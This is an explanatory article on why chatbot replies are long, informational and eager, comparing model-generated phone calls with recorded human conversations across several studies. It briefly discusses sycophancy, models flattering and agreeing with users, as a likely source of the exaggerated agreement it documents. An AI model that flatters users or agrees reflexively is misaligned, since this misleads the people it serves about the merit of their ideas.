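# Why chatbots sound eager and informational, and how their talk differs from human speech

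## How conversation differs from informational writing, and how a chatbot is trained

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their competitors run on large language models, which are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. A chatbot's answer tends to be long and dense with nouns, and it often begins by agreeing with the user or praising the question. People in conversation take much shorter turns, some of them only "uh-huh" or "oh". The usual explanation is that the models learn an informational style from web text and become eager during the later training that turns them into assistants.

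Two short texts, both made up for illustration, show the contrast. In the first, two strangers are talking on the phone about gardening, with a slash wherever the other person starts to speak:

> So, uh, do you grow anything yourself? / Well, I tried tomatoes once, but I think the squirrels got most of them. / Oh no. / Yeah, it was, it was really kind of sad. / Uh-huh. / So I don't know, I'm not sure I'll do it again. / Okay, well, what do you do with the space? / Oh, it's, it's mostly just weeds now.

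In the second, someone has typed the remark about tomatoes and squirrels to a chatbot, which replies:

> What a wonderful project! Squirrel damage is a common frustration for home gardeners, especially during dry summer months. Effective protection usually requires a combination of physical barriers and early harvesting. Cover the plants with wire mesh, and pick the fruit at the slightest sign of color. I'd be very happy to help you design a squirrel-proof layout for your garden!

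The reply has three traits that the phone call lacks. The sentences about squirrel damage and effective protection have an informational style and could appear in a gardening encyclopedia. The opening exclamation and the closing offer have an eager tone, meaning more agreement, praise, expressed pleasure and offers of help than people use in the same situation. The sentence about wire mesh has instruction-like phrasing, giving advice where a human partner would only respond, as the caller does with "oh no". Outside chatbots, these traits can easily occur separately. An encyclopedia entry is informational but not enthusiastic, a recipe gives instructions without enthusiasm, and a thank-you card is enthusiastic but not informational. The traits may well have different causes in chatbots.

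### What talk demands of the people talking

Speech is gone as soon as it is said, with no chance to reread or revise it, so people on the phone plan their replies while still working out what the other person means. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, link many peculiarities of conversation to this pressure. Turns are short because speakers can plan only so much at once and because listeners keep giving them feedback. In Switchboard, a corpus of about 2,500 recorded phone conversations between people matched to discuss a set topic, turns in the main part of a call are about 14 words long.

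People rely heavily on small words, called coordination markers, to coordinate a conversation. "Uh-huh" is a backchannel, a short signal that shows understanding without taking the turn from the other speaker. "Oh" marks a change in what the speaker knows or has in mind. "Okay" marks a shift from one part of the conversation to another. In the made-up call, it ends the discussion of the lost tomatoes and allows a new question. When understanding fails anyway, people repair it immediately, for instance by asking "the what?" so that the other person repeats the word.

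People also have to coordinate how a conversation begins and ends. On the phone, they greet each other, say who they are and check that the other person has time. Ending a call is more delicate, because wanting to stop can seem rude. Callers often exchange "okay"s to move toward the end, and those who announce that they have to go tend to give an outside reason. They may then say it was nice to talk and wish each other well.

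Most writing doesn't need any of this. The reader is absent while the writer works, so there is nobody to acknowledge and no turn to hand over, and a writer who spots a likely misunderstanding rewrites the sentence before anyone sees it. Written dialogue also omits most of these features. Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* (2025) makes the comparison with bad film scripts, which sound artificial because the scriptwriters kept the content words and left out "so", "well" and "anyway". Mayor and colleagues suspect that the dialogue in pretraining data is mostly written dialogue like this, including a good deal of fiction.

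### Register, and how linguists measure it

A register is a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as phone talk, news or how-to pages. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from style, a looser term that also covers the habits of a single author or group. The standard method for comparing registers is multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) summarizes the method.

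For his 1988 study, Biber used a program to count 67 grammatical features, such as nouns, contractions and past-tense verbs, in texts from 15 written and 6 spoken registers of English. He then used factor analysis, a statistical procedure, to find groups of features whose frequencies vary together from text to text. Each group is called a dimension. Most dimensions have two poles, and a text that uses the features of one pole often will rarely use those of the other. Once the groups are found, the linguist works out what the features in each have in common and names the dimension.

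To score a text, the analyst first puts the features on a common scale, because nouns are far more frequent than, say, hedges:

z = (rate of the feature in this text − average rate in the corpus) ÷ standard deviation of that rate

The text's score on a dimension is the sum of the z values for the features at the positive pole minus the sum for those at the negative pole.

Biber named the first dimension "involved versus informational production". The involved pole has first and second person pronouns, "it", contractions, present-tense verbs, questions with "what" or "why", and verbs of thinking and knowing, often without a following "that" ("I think the squirrels got them"). It also has hedges such as "kind of", emphatics such as "really", amplifiers such as "very" and discourse particles such as "well". The informational pole has nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives before nouns,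 and a varied vocabulary. Biber and Egbert see purpose and the circumstances of production as influences on these patterns. People chatting care about each other and their attitudes, while a manual exists to convey facts. Speakers under time pressure produce short, reduced clauses, while writers can edit their text to pack information into noun phrases.

Phone conversations have the highest average score of any register, somewhat above 35. Face-to-face conversation scores about 35, general fiction near 0, and editorials and writing about hobbies around −10. Academic prose and press reportage score about −15, and official documents score lower still. Differences between registers account for 84 percent of the variation in the scores. Personal letters score about 20, higher than interviews or spontaneous speeches, so being written does not by itself make a text informational. Web pages vary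 too. In a similar analysis by Alkiek and colleagues, discussion forums and question-and-answer pages were on the involved side, opposite technical reports and encyclopedia articles.

Both made-up texts are 60 words long, so their counts can be compared directly. Biber and Egbert do not list the features in the last three rows for this dimension.

| Feature | Phone call | Chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|
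| First and second person pronouns | 8 | 3 |
| "It" | 5 | 0 |
| Contractions | 5 | 1 |
| Verbs of thinking and knowing | 2 | 0 |
| Hedges, emphatics and amplifiers | 3 | 1 |
| Nouns | 4 | 20 |
| Prepositions | 2 | 7 |
| Adjectives before a noun | 0 | 8 |
| Words of seven letters or more | 4 | 16 |
| "Oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" | 4 | 0 |
| Praise and offers of help | 0 | 2 |
| Commands | 0 | 2 |

Sixty words are too few for a reliable score, and the examples are exaggerated. But all three of the chatbot's personal pronouns, its only contraction and its only amplifier are in its closing offer of help. Eagerness therefore moves a text towards the involved end of Biber's first dimension, while dense explanation moves it towards the informational end. A chatbot could become more effusive and more encyclopedic at once with little change in its score, so a study that reports only this score measures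 the informational style but provides little information about the other two traits.

### The stages of training

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and what counts as success changes from one stage to the next.

Pretraining is by far the largest. The model works through an enormous collection of text and, at every position, estimates how likely each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model so that the token that really came next becomes more likely. Formally, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out, the model maximizes the sum, over all positions t, of

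log P(token t | all tokens before t)

This objective does not favor answering a question over continuing the text in any other plausible way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009.

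After pretraining, a model is called a base model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as a mixture of speakers. Its prediction is in effect an average over these speakers, weighted by how well each one fits the text so far. On this view, pretraining gives a model many voices, and a base model given half a phone call should continue it as a phone call.

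That picture fits older base models best. Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter phase on selected data that often includes instructions and answers, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports including such text deliberately, to prepare its open model for later training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, describes going further by generating roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining and adding chat-format records of AI agents at work during midtraining. Because a base model of this kind has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, comparing it with the finished assistant shows the effects of assistant training less clearly.

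Assistant training proper begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on example conversations with the same objective as before, except that only the tokens of the assistant's reply count. It learns to answer a message with the sort of reply the examples contain. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as shaping how a model responds more than adding to what it can do. The wording of the examples therefore matters a great deal, and much of it comes from other models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers used about 4.9 million GPU hours to generate synthetic data for the stages after pretraining.

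In preference tuning, people, or models standing in for them, compare several replies to the same message and pick the best one, rather than writing a model answer for the chatbot to copy. Developers can train a reward model on these choices to score replies, then adjust the chatbot towards replies with high scores. Other methods train the chatbot on the comparisons directly. Lambert regards this stage as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to put into words. Its effect on tone depends on what the judges like, and developers can steer it. For example, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of the replies in their preference data so that Olmo 3 Instruct would learn to be concise.

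Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards bases the reward on a check instead of a judge's preferences. The model attempts a task many times, a program determines whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A correct proof earns the same reward with or without a cheerful opening. The reward is not always independent of tone, since the Olmo 3 developers extended this stage to general chat, which often has no single correct answer to check.

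The stages often come in that order, but not always. Olmo 3 Instruct follows this order. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers first trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, then merged them into one and did supervised fine-tuning last. The overview of the family's training mentions preference tuning only for two of the smaller models, to stop them from repeating themselves in loops. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning. The claim that assistant training adds eagerness is too broad to test, because assistant training consists of several procedures and two chatbots may not have gone through the same ones.

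### The explanation as separate claims

One half of the usual explanation is that the informational style comes from pretraining text. *Towards Anthropomorphic Conversational AI Part I* (2025) gives the common version, that models learn mainly from books, articles and research papers and so are better at structured writing than at informal speech. If that is right, a base model that continues a real conversation should already use more nouns and fewer pronouns than the people in it did, and pretraining on more conversational text should reduce the gap. The claim would be weaker if base models stayed close to the human speakers and the gap appeared only after instruction tuning (all the later training that makes a base model answer requests). The mixture view gives some reason to expect that base models will stay close, at least where the preceding text makes the situation clear.

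The other half is that assistant training causes the eager tone. Evidence for this would be base models that are no more effusive than people in the same conversation, and tuned versions of the same models that are more effusive. Removing praise from the example replies, or from what raters reward, and checking whether the model stops praising would be a stronger test. The claim would be weakened if base models gushed just as much, or if raters were indifferent to gushing. Mayor and colleagues attribute much of what they observed to a shortage of spoken data, but they suggest that exaggerated agreement may stem from sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with users. Sycophancy could have causes quite independent of that shortage. If so, adding phone transcripts to the training data would bring back the missing "uh-huh"s without reducing praise like "wonderful project."

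The usual explanation doesn't settle which stage of training produces instruction-like phrasing. It could come from pretraining, since the web is full of how-to pages, or from supervised fine-tuning, where the example conversations consist largely of requests and answers. A model that has seen few other kinds of conversation may treat a casual remark about squirrels as another request. An observation in Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, favors fine-tuning as the cause. The researchers gave models the opening of a human text to continue. Base models continued it, but instruction-tuned models tended to answer questions in it, summarize it or rate it until they were explicitly told to carry on. The researchers ran into this problem while collecting data and did not measure how often it happened. A proper test would give a base model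 and its tuned version the same everyday remarks and count how often each responds with advice.

Comparing a finished chatbot with human speakers can't show which stage of training caused a difference, because the chatbot has been through all of them. Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning is more informative, but the two versions rarely get identical input. For instance, Kang and colleagues gave base models only the dialogue but also told the tuned models to simulate the user, so some of the difference they found could come from that instruction.

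### Default voice and the ability to imitate

Such instructions also change what an experiment measures. A model's default voice is how it writes when the user says nothing about style. An experiment that asks a model to imitate a phone call measures how well it can imitate one, and a model may do this well without any change in its default voice.

The evidence on imitation is mixed. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) cites work in which language models passed for human in written chat. But when Mayor and colleagues asked models to imitate Switchboard callers, the output differed from the recordings in turn length, agreement and the use of "uh-huh". Milička and colleagues gave 16 models the first 500 words of a text and compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. Most of the models drifted towards a more informational style. The human authors did too, by 1.5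 points on average between the first part of a text and the second, so some drift is normal. A few combinations of model, prompt and settings stayed very close to the original style.

If a model can write convincing phone talk on request, its training data must have included enough of it, so a shortage of such text cannot explain why the model does not talk that way by default. If it fails, its training data may have included too little real speech, or instruction tuning may have narrowed the range of styles it could once produce. Kang and colleagues argue for the second explanation, describing instruction tuning as giving the model one consistent voice whatever the context. Running the same test on the base version of the model would help to distinguish the two explanations, provided that the base model was not also trained on chatbot conversations.

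## Generated phone conversations compared with recorded ones

A model's imitation of a phone call can be compared closely with a real call because the two can share a topic and the same kind of speakers, though the imitation doesn't show the model's default voice. Mayor and colleagues took 200 conversations from Switchboard and had language models write a counterpart to each one, matching the topic and the callers' gender, age and education. They counted the differences, then asked people to tell the transcripts apart.

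### How the researchers produced the calls

The models wrote six sets of about 200 calls each. Two sets came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and two from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024. The other two came from the smaller open models Vicuna and Wayfarer. Vicuna is Meta's Llama 2 with further training on assistant chats, and Wayfarer is Llama 3.3 with further training on role-play.

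The basic prompt followed the instructions that the Switchboard callers had received. The researchers told the model to play a person of a certain gender, age and education who was on the phone with a stranger, gave it the topic, and set a length of 50 turns. One of the GPT-4 sets had only this prompt. Its openings and closings turned out thin, so for every other set the researchers also asked for greetings, introductions and small talk at the start and a polite ending, for instance with good wishes. For all but one of these later sets, which came from Claude, they asked for "okay", "oh" and "uh-huh" as well, so that the talk would sound natural. (One Claude set also had an instruction to vary the format of its turns, but the paper's table and its text disagree about which.)

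GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn per request. Each request contained the call so far, beginning with an exchange of "Hello!", and a description of the person whose turn it was to speak. Vicuna and Wayfarer could not follow this procedure and produced many turns at once, so the researchers let them write each call in a single response.

Many transcripts of the recorded Switchboard calls lack the beginning or the end. Mayor and colleagues replaced calls until they had 200 with a closing, but found only 52 with a complete opening.

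### Long turns and misplaced small words

The table shows average turn length and the rates of three coordination markers in the main body of the calls, with rows ordered from shortest to longest average turn.

| Calls | Words per turn, main body | Words per turn, closing | "Oh" per 100 words | "Okay" per 100 words | "Uh-huh" per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded callers | 14.0 | 5.5 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
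| Vicuna | 16.7 | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Wayfarer | 19.1 | 12.5 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 52.7 | 29.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 56.4 | 37.6 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Claude, markers requested | 78.3 | 53.8 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Claude, markers not requested | 83.6 | 55.6 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

GPT-4 and Claude wrote turns about four to six times as long as the callers' turns. The gap was wider at the end of the call, where people used five or six words per turn and Claude used more than 50. Mayor and colleagues doubt that anyone would say such turns aloud or have the patience to listen to them.

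The human figure does not depend much on how one divides a recording into turns. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026), a study of speech recognition for voice agents, joined stretches of speech by the same speaker when less than a second of silence separated them. Under that rule, turns average 16.5 words in Switchboard and 14.2 in CallHome, a corpus of calls between friends and relatives.

The length of the generated turns is less stable. The prompts, as Mayor and colleagues describe them, did not mention turn length, so the models may have defaulted to the length of an ordinary chatbot answer. Generated turns can also be too short. In *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026), a study of Turkish, synthetic turns average 8.7 words, while turns in six real recordings average 26.9. The synthetic turns are short, complete sentences, while the real ones contain pauses and continue past the listener's backchannels, which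 the study does not count as ending a turn.

When the researchers asked for coordination markers, GPT-4 wrote "oh" about seven times as often as it did without the request, and Claude about ten times as often. Claude's rate of 0.68 per 100 words was close to the human rate of 0.57. But Claude's turns were so long that this rate put an "oh" in most of them, and 77 percent began with the word. The callers said "oh" roughly once every twelve turns. They also used it in brief responses while listening, such as "oh for sure", whereas the models put it at the start of long contributions.

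The rate per 100 words makes the gap in "uh-huh" look larger than it is. At 14 words per turn, the callers said it about once every seven turns. Claude, when asked for markers, wrote it about once every nine. But the callers mostly used it as a backchannel, while the models often followed it with a full turn of their own. The procedure gave them little opportunity to do otherwise, since each request called for a response to a finished turn and a model could not interject partway through one.

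In the generated conversations, "okay" was hardly ever a response to the request, and GPT-4 and Claude used the word mostly as an adjective, as in "that's perfectly okay".

Models do better at some of this when the task is narrower. *DuplexGen* (2026) used a language model to rewrite written dialogues in a spoken style and compared the user's lines with Switchboard. The fillers came close to those in natural speech, though the rewritten lines had fewer repetitions. Models can evidently produce these words, but they leave most of them out unless asked, and then have trouble placing them.

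### Agreement, and how much of it the researchers asked for

In the GPT-4 set with the basic prompt, 24 percent of all turns began with "absolutely", and another 7.5 percent used "I couldn't agree more". The prompt did not ask for friendliness beyond the greeting, so these figures are the study's clearest evidence of an eager tone. Mayor and colleagues also found significantly more questions in each of the six generated sets than in the recordings.

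The closings are harder to interpret. The models expressed pleasure at the conversation about as often as the human callers did, but much more effusively. They also took polite phrases about future contact literally, and in many generated calls the two speakers made an appointment to talk again or to meet. However, the researchers had suggested expressing pleasure and mentioning future contact for every set except the basic GPT-4 one. Mayor and colleagues give examples of how much more strongly the models did both, but do not measure the difference.

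"Nice to meet you" appears in more than 80 percent of the openings generated with the detailed instructions, compared with 23 percent of the recorded ones, but the researchers had asked the models to express pleasure at meeting. "How are you" is better evidence of a difference between the models and people, because GPT-4 wrote it nearly every time even with the basic prompt, and fewer than 30 percent of the recorded openings have it. The models tended to include a feature either always or never, while the callers varied. Some of that variety came from the callers' circumstances, since they were employees of Texas Instruments and a few discovered that they already knew each other.

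The recorded callers took 12 turns on average to reach the assigned topic, while GPT-4 with the basic prompt took about four. Most callers said "okay" in both the opening and the closing (it occurs in 83 percent of the recorded closings), but GPT-4 and Claude almost never used it in either.

Another sign of agreement is linguistic alignment, the reuse of a partner's words, sentence patterns or meanings. Mayor and colleagues measured it with a program that compares each turn with the next and gives more similar pairs higher scores. They scored ten successive pairs after the topic began and averaged the first five and the last five separately. The program drops turns of fewer than three words, so the callers' many "uh-huh"s cannot have lowered their scores. Each cell gives the average for the first five pairs, then the average for the last five.

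| Calls | Meaning | Sentence patterns | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded callers | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.03 |
| Vicuna | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| Wayfarer | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.18, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.10 |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Claude, markers requested | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.34, 0.37 | 0.05, 0.06 |
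| Claude, markers not requested | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.36, 0.40 | 0.04, 0.04 |

GPT-4 and Claude score well above the human callers on similarity in meaning and sentence patterns, and their scores rise during the call while the human scores gradually fall. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) similarly reports that successive turns are closer in meaning in model-written chats than in two collections of human chats.

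Turn length, rather than eagerness, may account for a good part of these scores. The rows are in order of turn length, and the scores for meaning and sentence patterns rise in nearly the same order. Two long turns have more chances to share something than two short ones. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, checked this for grammar, using short written dialogues in which a model's reply replaces a person's. All eight instruction-tuned models reused more grammatical patterns from the preceding turn than the human reply had, but their replies also contained more patterns overall. Once Eberstadt held that number constant, the excess shrank in seven of the eight models and was no longer detectable in three. A similar correction to the Switchboard comparison might leave a much smaller difference between GPT-4 and the callers.

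These results include little instruction-like phrasing because the researchers first removed the worst of it. They discarded 12 generated calls (11 from GPT-4 and one from Vicuna), about one in a hundred, for lists of advice that ran over several turns and similar departures from conversation. Mayor and colleagues did not count how often speakers in the remaining calls gave advice where a human caller would have sympathized.

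The study also did not count nouns, pronouns or the other features of Biber's first dimension. An 80-word turn may well be dense and encyclopedic, but it could also be a rambling anecdote. The study is therefore good evidence that these models wrote long turns and agreed a great deal, but only indirect evidence that their style was informational.

### One turn at a time, or the whole call at once

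Vicuna's turns were only about three words longer than the callers', and its scores for meaning were identical to theirs. These results are hard to explain if training on web text and assistant chats is enough to make a model bad at imitating phone calls, as is usually assumed. Vicuna was trained on chats with assistants, and nothing suggests that its pretraining text was unusually rich in speech, so its imitations should have been among the worst.

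The way the conversations were generated may explain the difference in turn length. Fifty turns of 17 words make 850 words, about as long as a thorough chatbot answer, while fifty turns of 80 words make 4,000. Fitting a whole call into one response therefore favors short turns, but generating one turn per request doesn't. The repetitive agreement could also come from the procedure. Each request to GPT-4 included the transcript it had written so far, and once several turns had begun with "absolutely", the next was likely to begin the same way.

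Mayor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may have helped Vicuna and Wayfarer. They did not test this by having GPT-4 and Claude write whole calls as well. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, varied the procedure, with newer models and a different kind of talk. They gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 the previous 30 turns of a real meeting or debate and asked for the next 30, in a human-like way and in the style of the earlier turns. The models wrote one turn, five turns or all 30 per request (for Claude Opus 4, only one or five). Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then scored how collaborative the speakers were from 1 to 10. Its scores matched those of five human annotators at least as well as the annotators matched each other.

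Writing all 30 turns at once made the talk more harmonious and less human than writing one turn at a time. The people in the recordings scored 5.7, while GPT-4.1 scored 8.6 turn by turn and 9.7 all at once, and GPT-5.1 scored 9.2 and 9.9. If the procedure fully explained Vicuna's success, writing everything at once should have made the talk more human. Both GPT models repeated themselves more when they wrote turn by turn, so writing that way may explain part of the rising linguistic alignment in GPT-4's phone calls, but it is less likely to explain the agreement.

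The phone-call study also had each model talk to itself, which complicates the comparison. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) connected three open voice models to one another and to copies of themselves. How often a model produced backchannels, such as "uh-huh", depended heavily on its partner. MiniCPM-o almost stopped producing them when paired with a copy of itself. A missing backchannel in a generated call may therefore reflect the model's partner as well as the model itself.

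Vicuna and Wayfarer scored better than GPT-4 and Claude, but they also differ from them in size, training data and training procedure, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Their scores still make it hard to argue that a model with ordinary web pretraining and assistant training must write phone calls in 50-word turns.

### Newer models and other recordings

GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are now old models. One of the researchers, Lucas Bietti, told Norwegian SciTech News in 2025 that improvements would most likely narrow the gap between human and artificial conversations, but key differences would probably remain. Later studies test this prediction only in part, because they use different recordings and measures.

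All three newer models in Kamoi and colleagues' experiment still scored far above the human level on agreement. In 30 turns, the people in the recordings averaged 1.4 remarks whose intention was unclear and 1.2 evasive answers. Interruptions and misunderstandings were rarer, each occurring about once in every three or four excerpts. GPT-4.1, writing one turn at a time, produced none of these in 300 conversations. The human figures for unclear remarks and evasive answers are probably somewhat too high, because o4-mini flagged both more readily than human annotators did, but the recorded speech was still less clear than GPT-4.1's conversations.

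Disagreement is a partial exception, because GPT-4.1 showed more persistent disagreement than the people did. All of the model's persistent disagreement came from one collection of formal debates, where it averaged 1.4 instances per excerpt, compared with 0.3 for the human debaters. Since the model could keep up an argument when the setting called for one, its agreeableness elsewhere seems to reflect an assumption about how meetings go more than an inability to disagree.

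Instructions made the models overcorrect here, as they had with "oh". Kamoi and colleagues listed ten kinds of inconsistent and uncollaborative behavior and told the models to include them as often as the preceding turns did. When GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time, its collaborativeness score fell from 8.6 to 1.3, far below the human score of 5.7. In one continuation by GPT-5.1, a professor's colleagues repeatedly misunderstood the professor about the same technical point, and the professor kept correcting them. When the models wrote all 30 turns in one response, the same instruction had almost no effect.

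Further training on human meetings and debates brought GPT-4.1 to exactly 5.7, but the average concealed a new problem. The model now repeated earlier statements about five times as often as people did. In one business meeting it produced a string of five successive turns consisting of "Exactly", "Yeah, that makes sense", "That's right", "Alright" and "Okay". These are short, human-sounding responses, and nobody in the meeting is adding anything. (Kamoi and colleagues had removed the fillers from their two most informal sets of recordings, so their experiment provides no evidence on "uh-huh".)

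In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) gave current voice systems casual recorded conversations up to the point where one person replied to the other. Each system also received a short description of the person who replied, and answered aloud in their place. The median reply from GPT Realtime and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had 2.6 to 3.0 times as many words as the person's actual reply, while Grok Voice's had 1.1 times as many.

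That is an improvement on four to six times, but the two results are not directly comparable. Bastani and Modarressi used only points where the person had replied with at least five words, which excludes every "uh-huh" and raises the human baseline. The systems were also answering a real person rather than a copy of themselves. Grok's result shows that a current commercial system can keep its replies close to human length. Shorter replies are not necessarily more human in other respects, though. The median similarity in wording between the systems' replies and the human ones was barely higher than for replies taken from elsewhere in the same conversation.

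The same test measured how often the systems stayed silent during pauses in which the recorded listener had said nothing. The commercial systems stayed silent in at most 2 percent of cases. Moshi and PersonaPlex, two open models that listen and speak at the same time, did so in 39 and 22 percent, respectively. Bastani and Modarressi attribute the difference largely to how the systems work, since their test requested a response from the commercial models as soon as a detector registered enough silence. Some of a chatbot's poor listening on the phone therefore comes from software that requests an answer, rather than from what the model learned from text.

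Generated turns also tend to be longer than human ones in talk with children and in interviews. According to *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026), utterances in a synthetic collection are longer than natural ones at every age. Even the dialogues meant for two-year-olds average 8.2 tokens per utterance, more than natural conversation among adults in the same comparison. *YIELD* (2026) compares models with human interviewers, who keep their turns short so that the other person talks. Prompted models largely failed to do this, and additional prompting did not reliably correct the problem.

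### What readers notice

In their second study, Mayor and colleagues asked people whether a transcript came from a real conversation or from bots. In one version, 741 participants each judged four turns from the opening, main body or closing of a call. In the other, 340 participants each judged an excerpt of at least 400 words and could earn a pound for the right answer. The table gives the percentage of judgments that a transcript was human.

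| Calls | Opening snippet | Main body snippet | Closing snippet | Long excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded callers | 29 | 61 | 43 | 64 |
| Vicuna | 28 | 61 | 47 | 18 |
| Wayfarer | 16 | 44 | 50 | 16 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 47 | 27 | 24 | 35 |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 38 | 24 | 27 | 32 |
| Claude, markers requested | 32 | 49 | 62 | 24 |
| Claude, markers not requested | 17 | 55 | 37 | 48 |

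When readers saw only four turns, they could barely tell real conversations from generated ones. They called 44 percent of the real snippets human and 38 percent of the generated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They were especially unlikely to call real openings human. With long excerpts, they called 64 percent of the recorded ones human and 29 percent of the generated ones, counting all models together. That difference is clear, but the 64 percent alone is not reliably better than guessing.

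Surprisingly, Vicuna and Wayfarer fooled the fewest readers of long excerpts, although their turn lengths and linguistic alignment were closest to the callers'. When not asked for markers, Claude wrote the longest turns and used almost no "oh" or "uh-huh", yet it fooled the most readers. Readers either did not rely on the features that the first study counted or could not see them well. A 400-word excerpt would contain around 24 turns of Vicuna's usual length but only about five of Claude's, so a repetitive pattern had far more chances to show in Vicuna's. Each figure for long excerpts rests on only four or five calls, so a single odd conversation could shift it considerably.

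Readers do not seem to have recognized the generated conversations by their warm endings. When the researchers had requested markers, readers judged 62 percent of Claude's closing snippets human, compared with 43 percent of the real ones. With 37 and 51 judgments, neither figure differs reliably from half. Still, if effusive goodbyes were an obvious sign of a machine, fewer of Claude's snippets should have been judged human. The repeated "oh" may have been easier to notice in longer excerpts from the same set, of which readers judged 24 percent human.

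Results differ for other kinds of conversation. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants mistook generated social-media-style group discussions for human ones 39 percent of the time, and Llama 3 70B fooled them more often than GPT-4o. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts judged transcripts of counseling sessions in which the therapist was either a person or a model. They marked 57 to 60 percent of the models' transcripts as AI, but also 51 percent of the human therapists', and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Counseling may be easy for a chatbot to imitate because good therapists, like chatbots, affirm what clients say and ask many questions.

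*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests whether models can identify which of two dialogues took place between humans. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 76 percent, so the transcripts contain usable clues, whether or not people notice them.

Developers can remove many of those clues with effort. *OSynth* (2026) reports that generated transcripts of office meetings had tidy story lines, perfect turn-taking and few dropped threads. To make them more realistic, one model compared each transcript with an excerpt from a real meeting and a second model revised it, for up to five rounds. When people saw a generated transcript beside a real one, they correctly identified unrevised output from Claude Haiku in 79.6 percent of trials and revised transcripts in 56.3 percent, where guessing would give 50. Current models can therefore write conversation that is hard to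 distinguish from real speech, at least in transcripts of meetings. This counts against the idea that they lack the necessary knowledge of speech, although the real excerpts may have supplied some of what their training text did not.

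## Model replies placed in real dialogues and chat logs

When a model writes both sides of a phone call, it responds only to its own text. Researchers can avoid this in two ways. They can remove one person's turn from a recorded conversation and have a model write a replacement, so that the person and the model answer the same words, or they can study logs of chatbots with real users. However, the partner in a recording cannot react to what the model wrote, and a chatbot log contains no human answer to the same message.

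### Turns inserted into phone calls

French, D'Mello and von der Wense (2024), in *Aligning to Adults Is Easy, Aligning to Children Is Hard*, took 10,000 excerpts from Switchboard. They gave 35 lines of a call to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, and asked for the next line. In one call, one caller described the judicial system as "attorney welfare", and the other answered that this may very well be. The first caller then said, "I, I hold it in the utmost contempt." ChatGPT's version of that line was, "It's definitely a possibility that needs to be looked into."

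The researchers measured linguistic alignment, meaning how closely each reply matched the line before it in grammar, wording and meaning. For grammar, they counted each part of speech in both lines and took the cosine similarity of the counts, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the lines have no part of speech in common. For wording, they did the same with counts of the words themselves. For meaning, they compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. As a baseline, they shuffled the replies among the conversations and scored them again. Each table cell shows the real score, then the shuffled one.

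| Replies | Grammar | Words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human callers | 0.444, 0.405 | 0.170, 0.117 | 0.308, 0.248 |
| ChatGPT | 0.443, 0.418 | 0.151, 0.117 | 0.340, 0.280 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.472, 0.421 | 0.207, 0.130 | 0.350, 0.277 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.213, 0.130 | 0.374, 0.286 |

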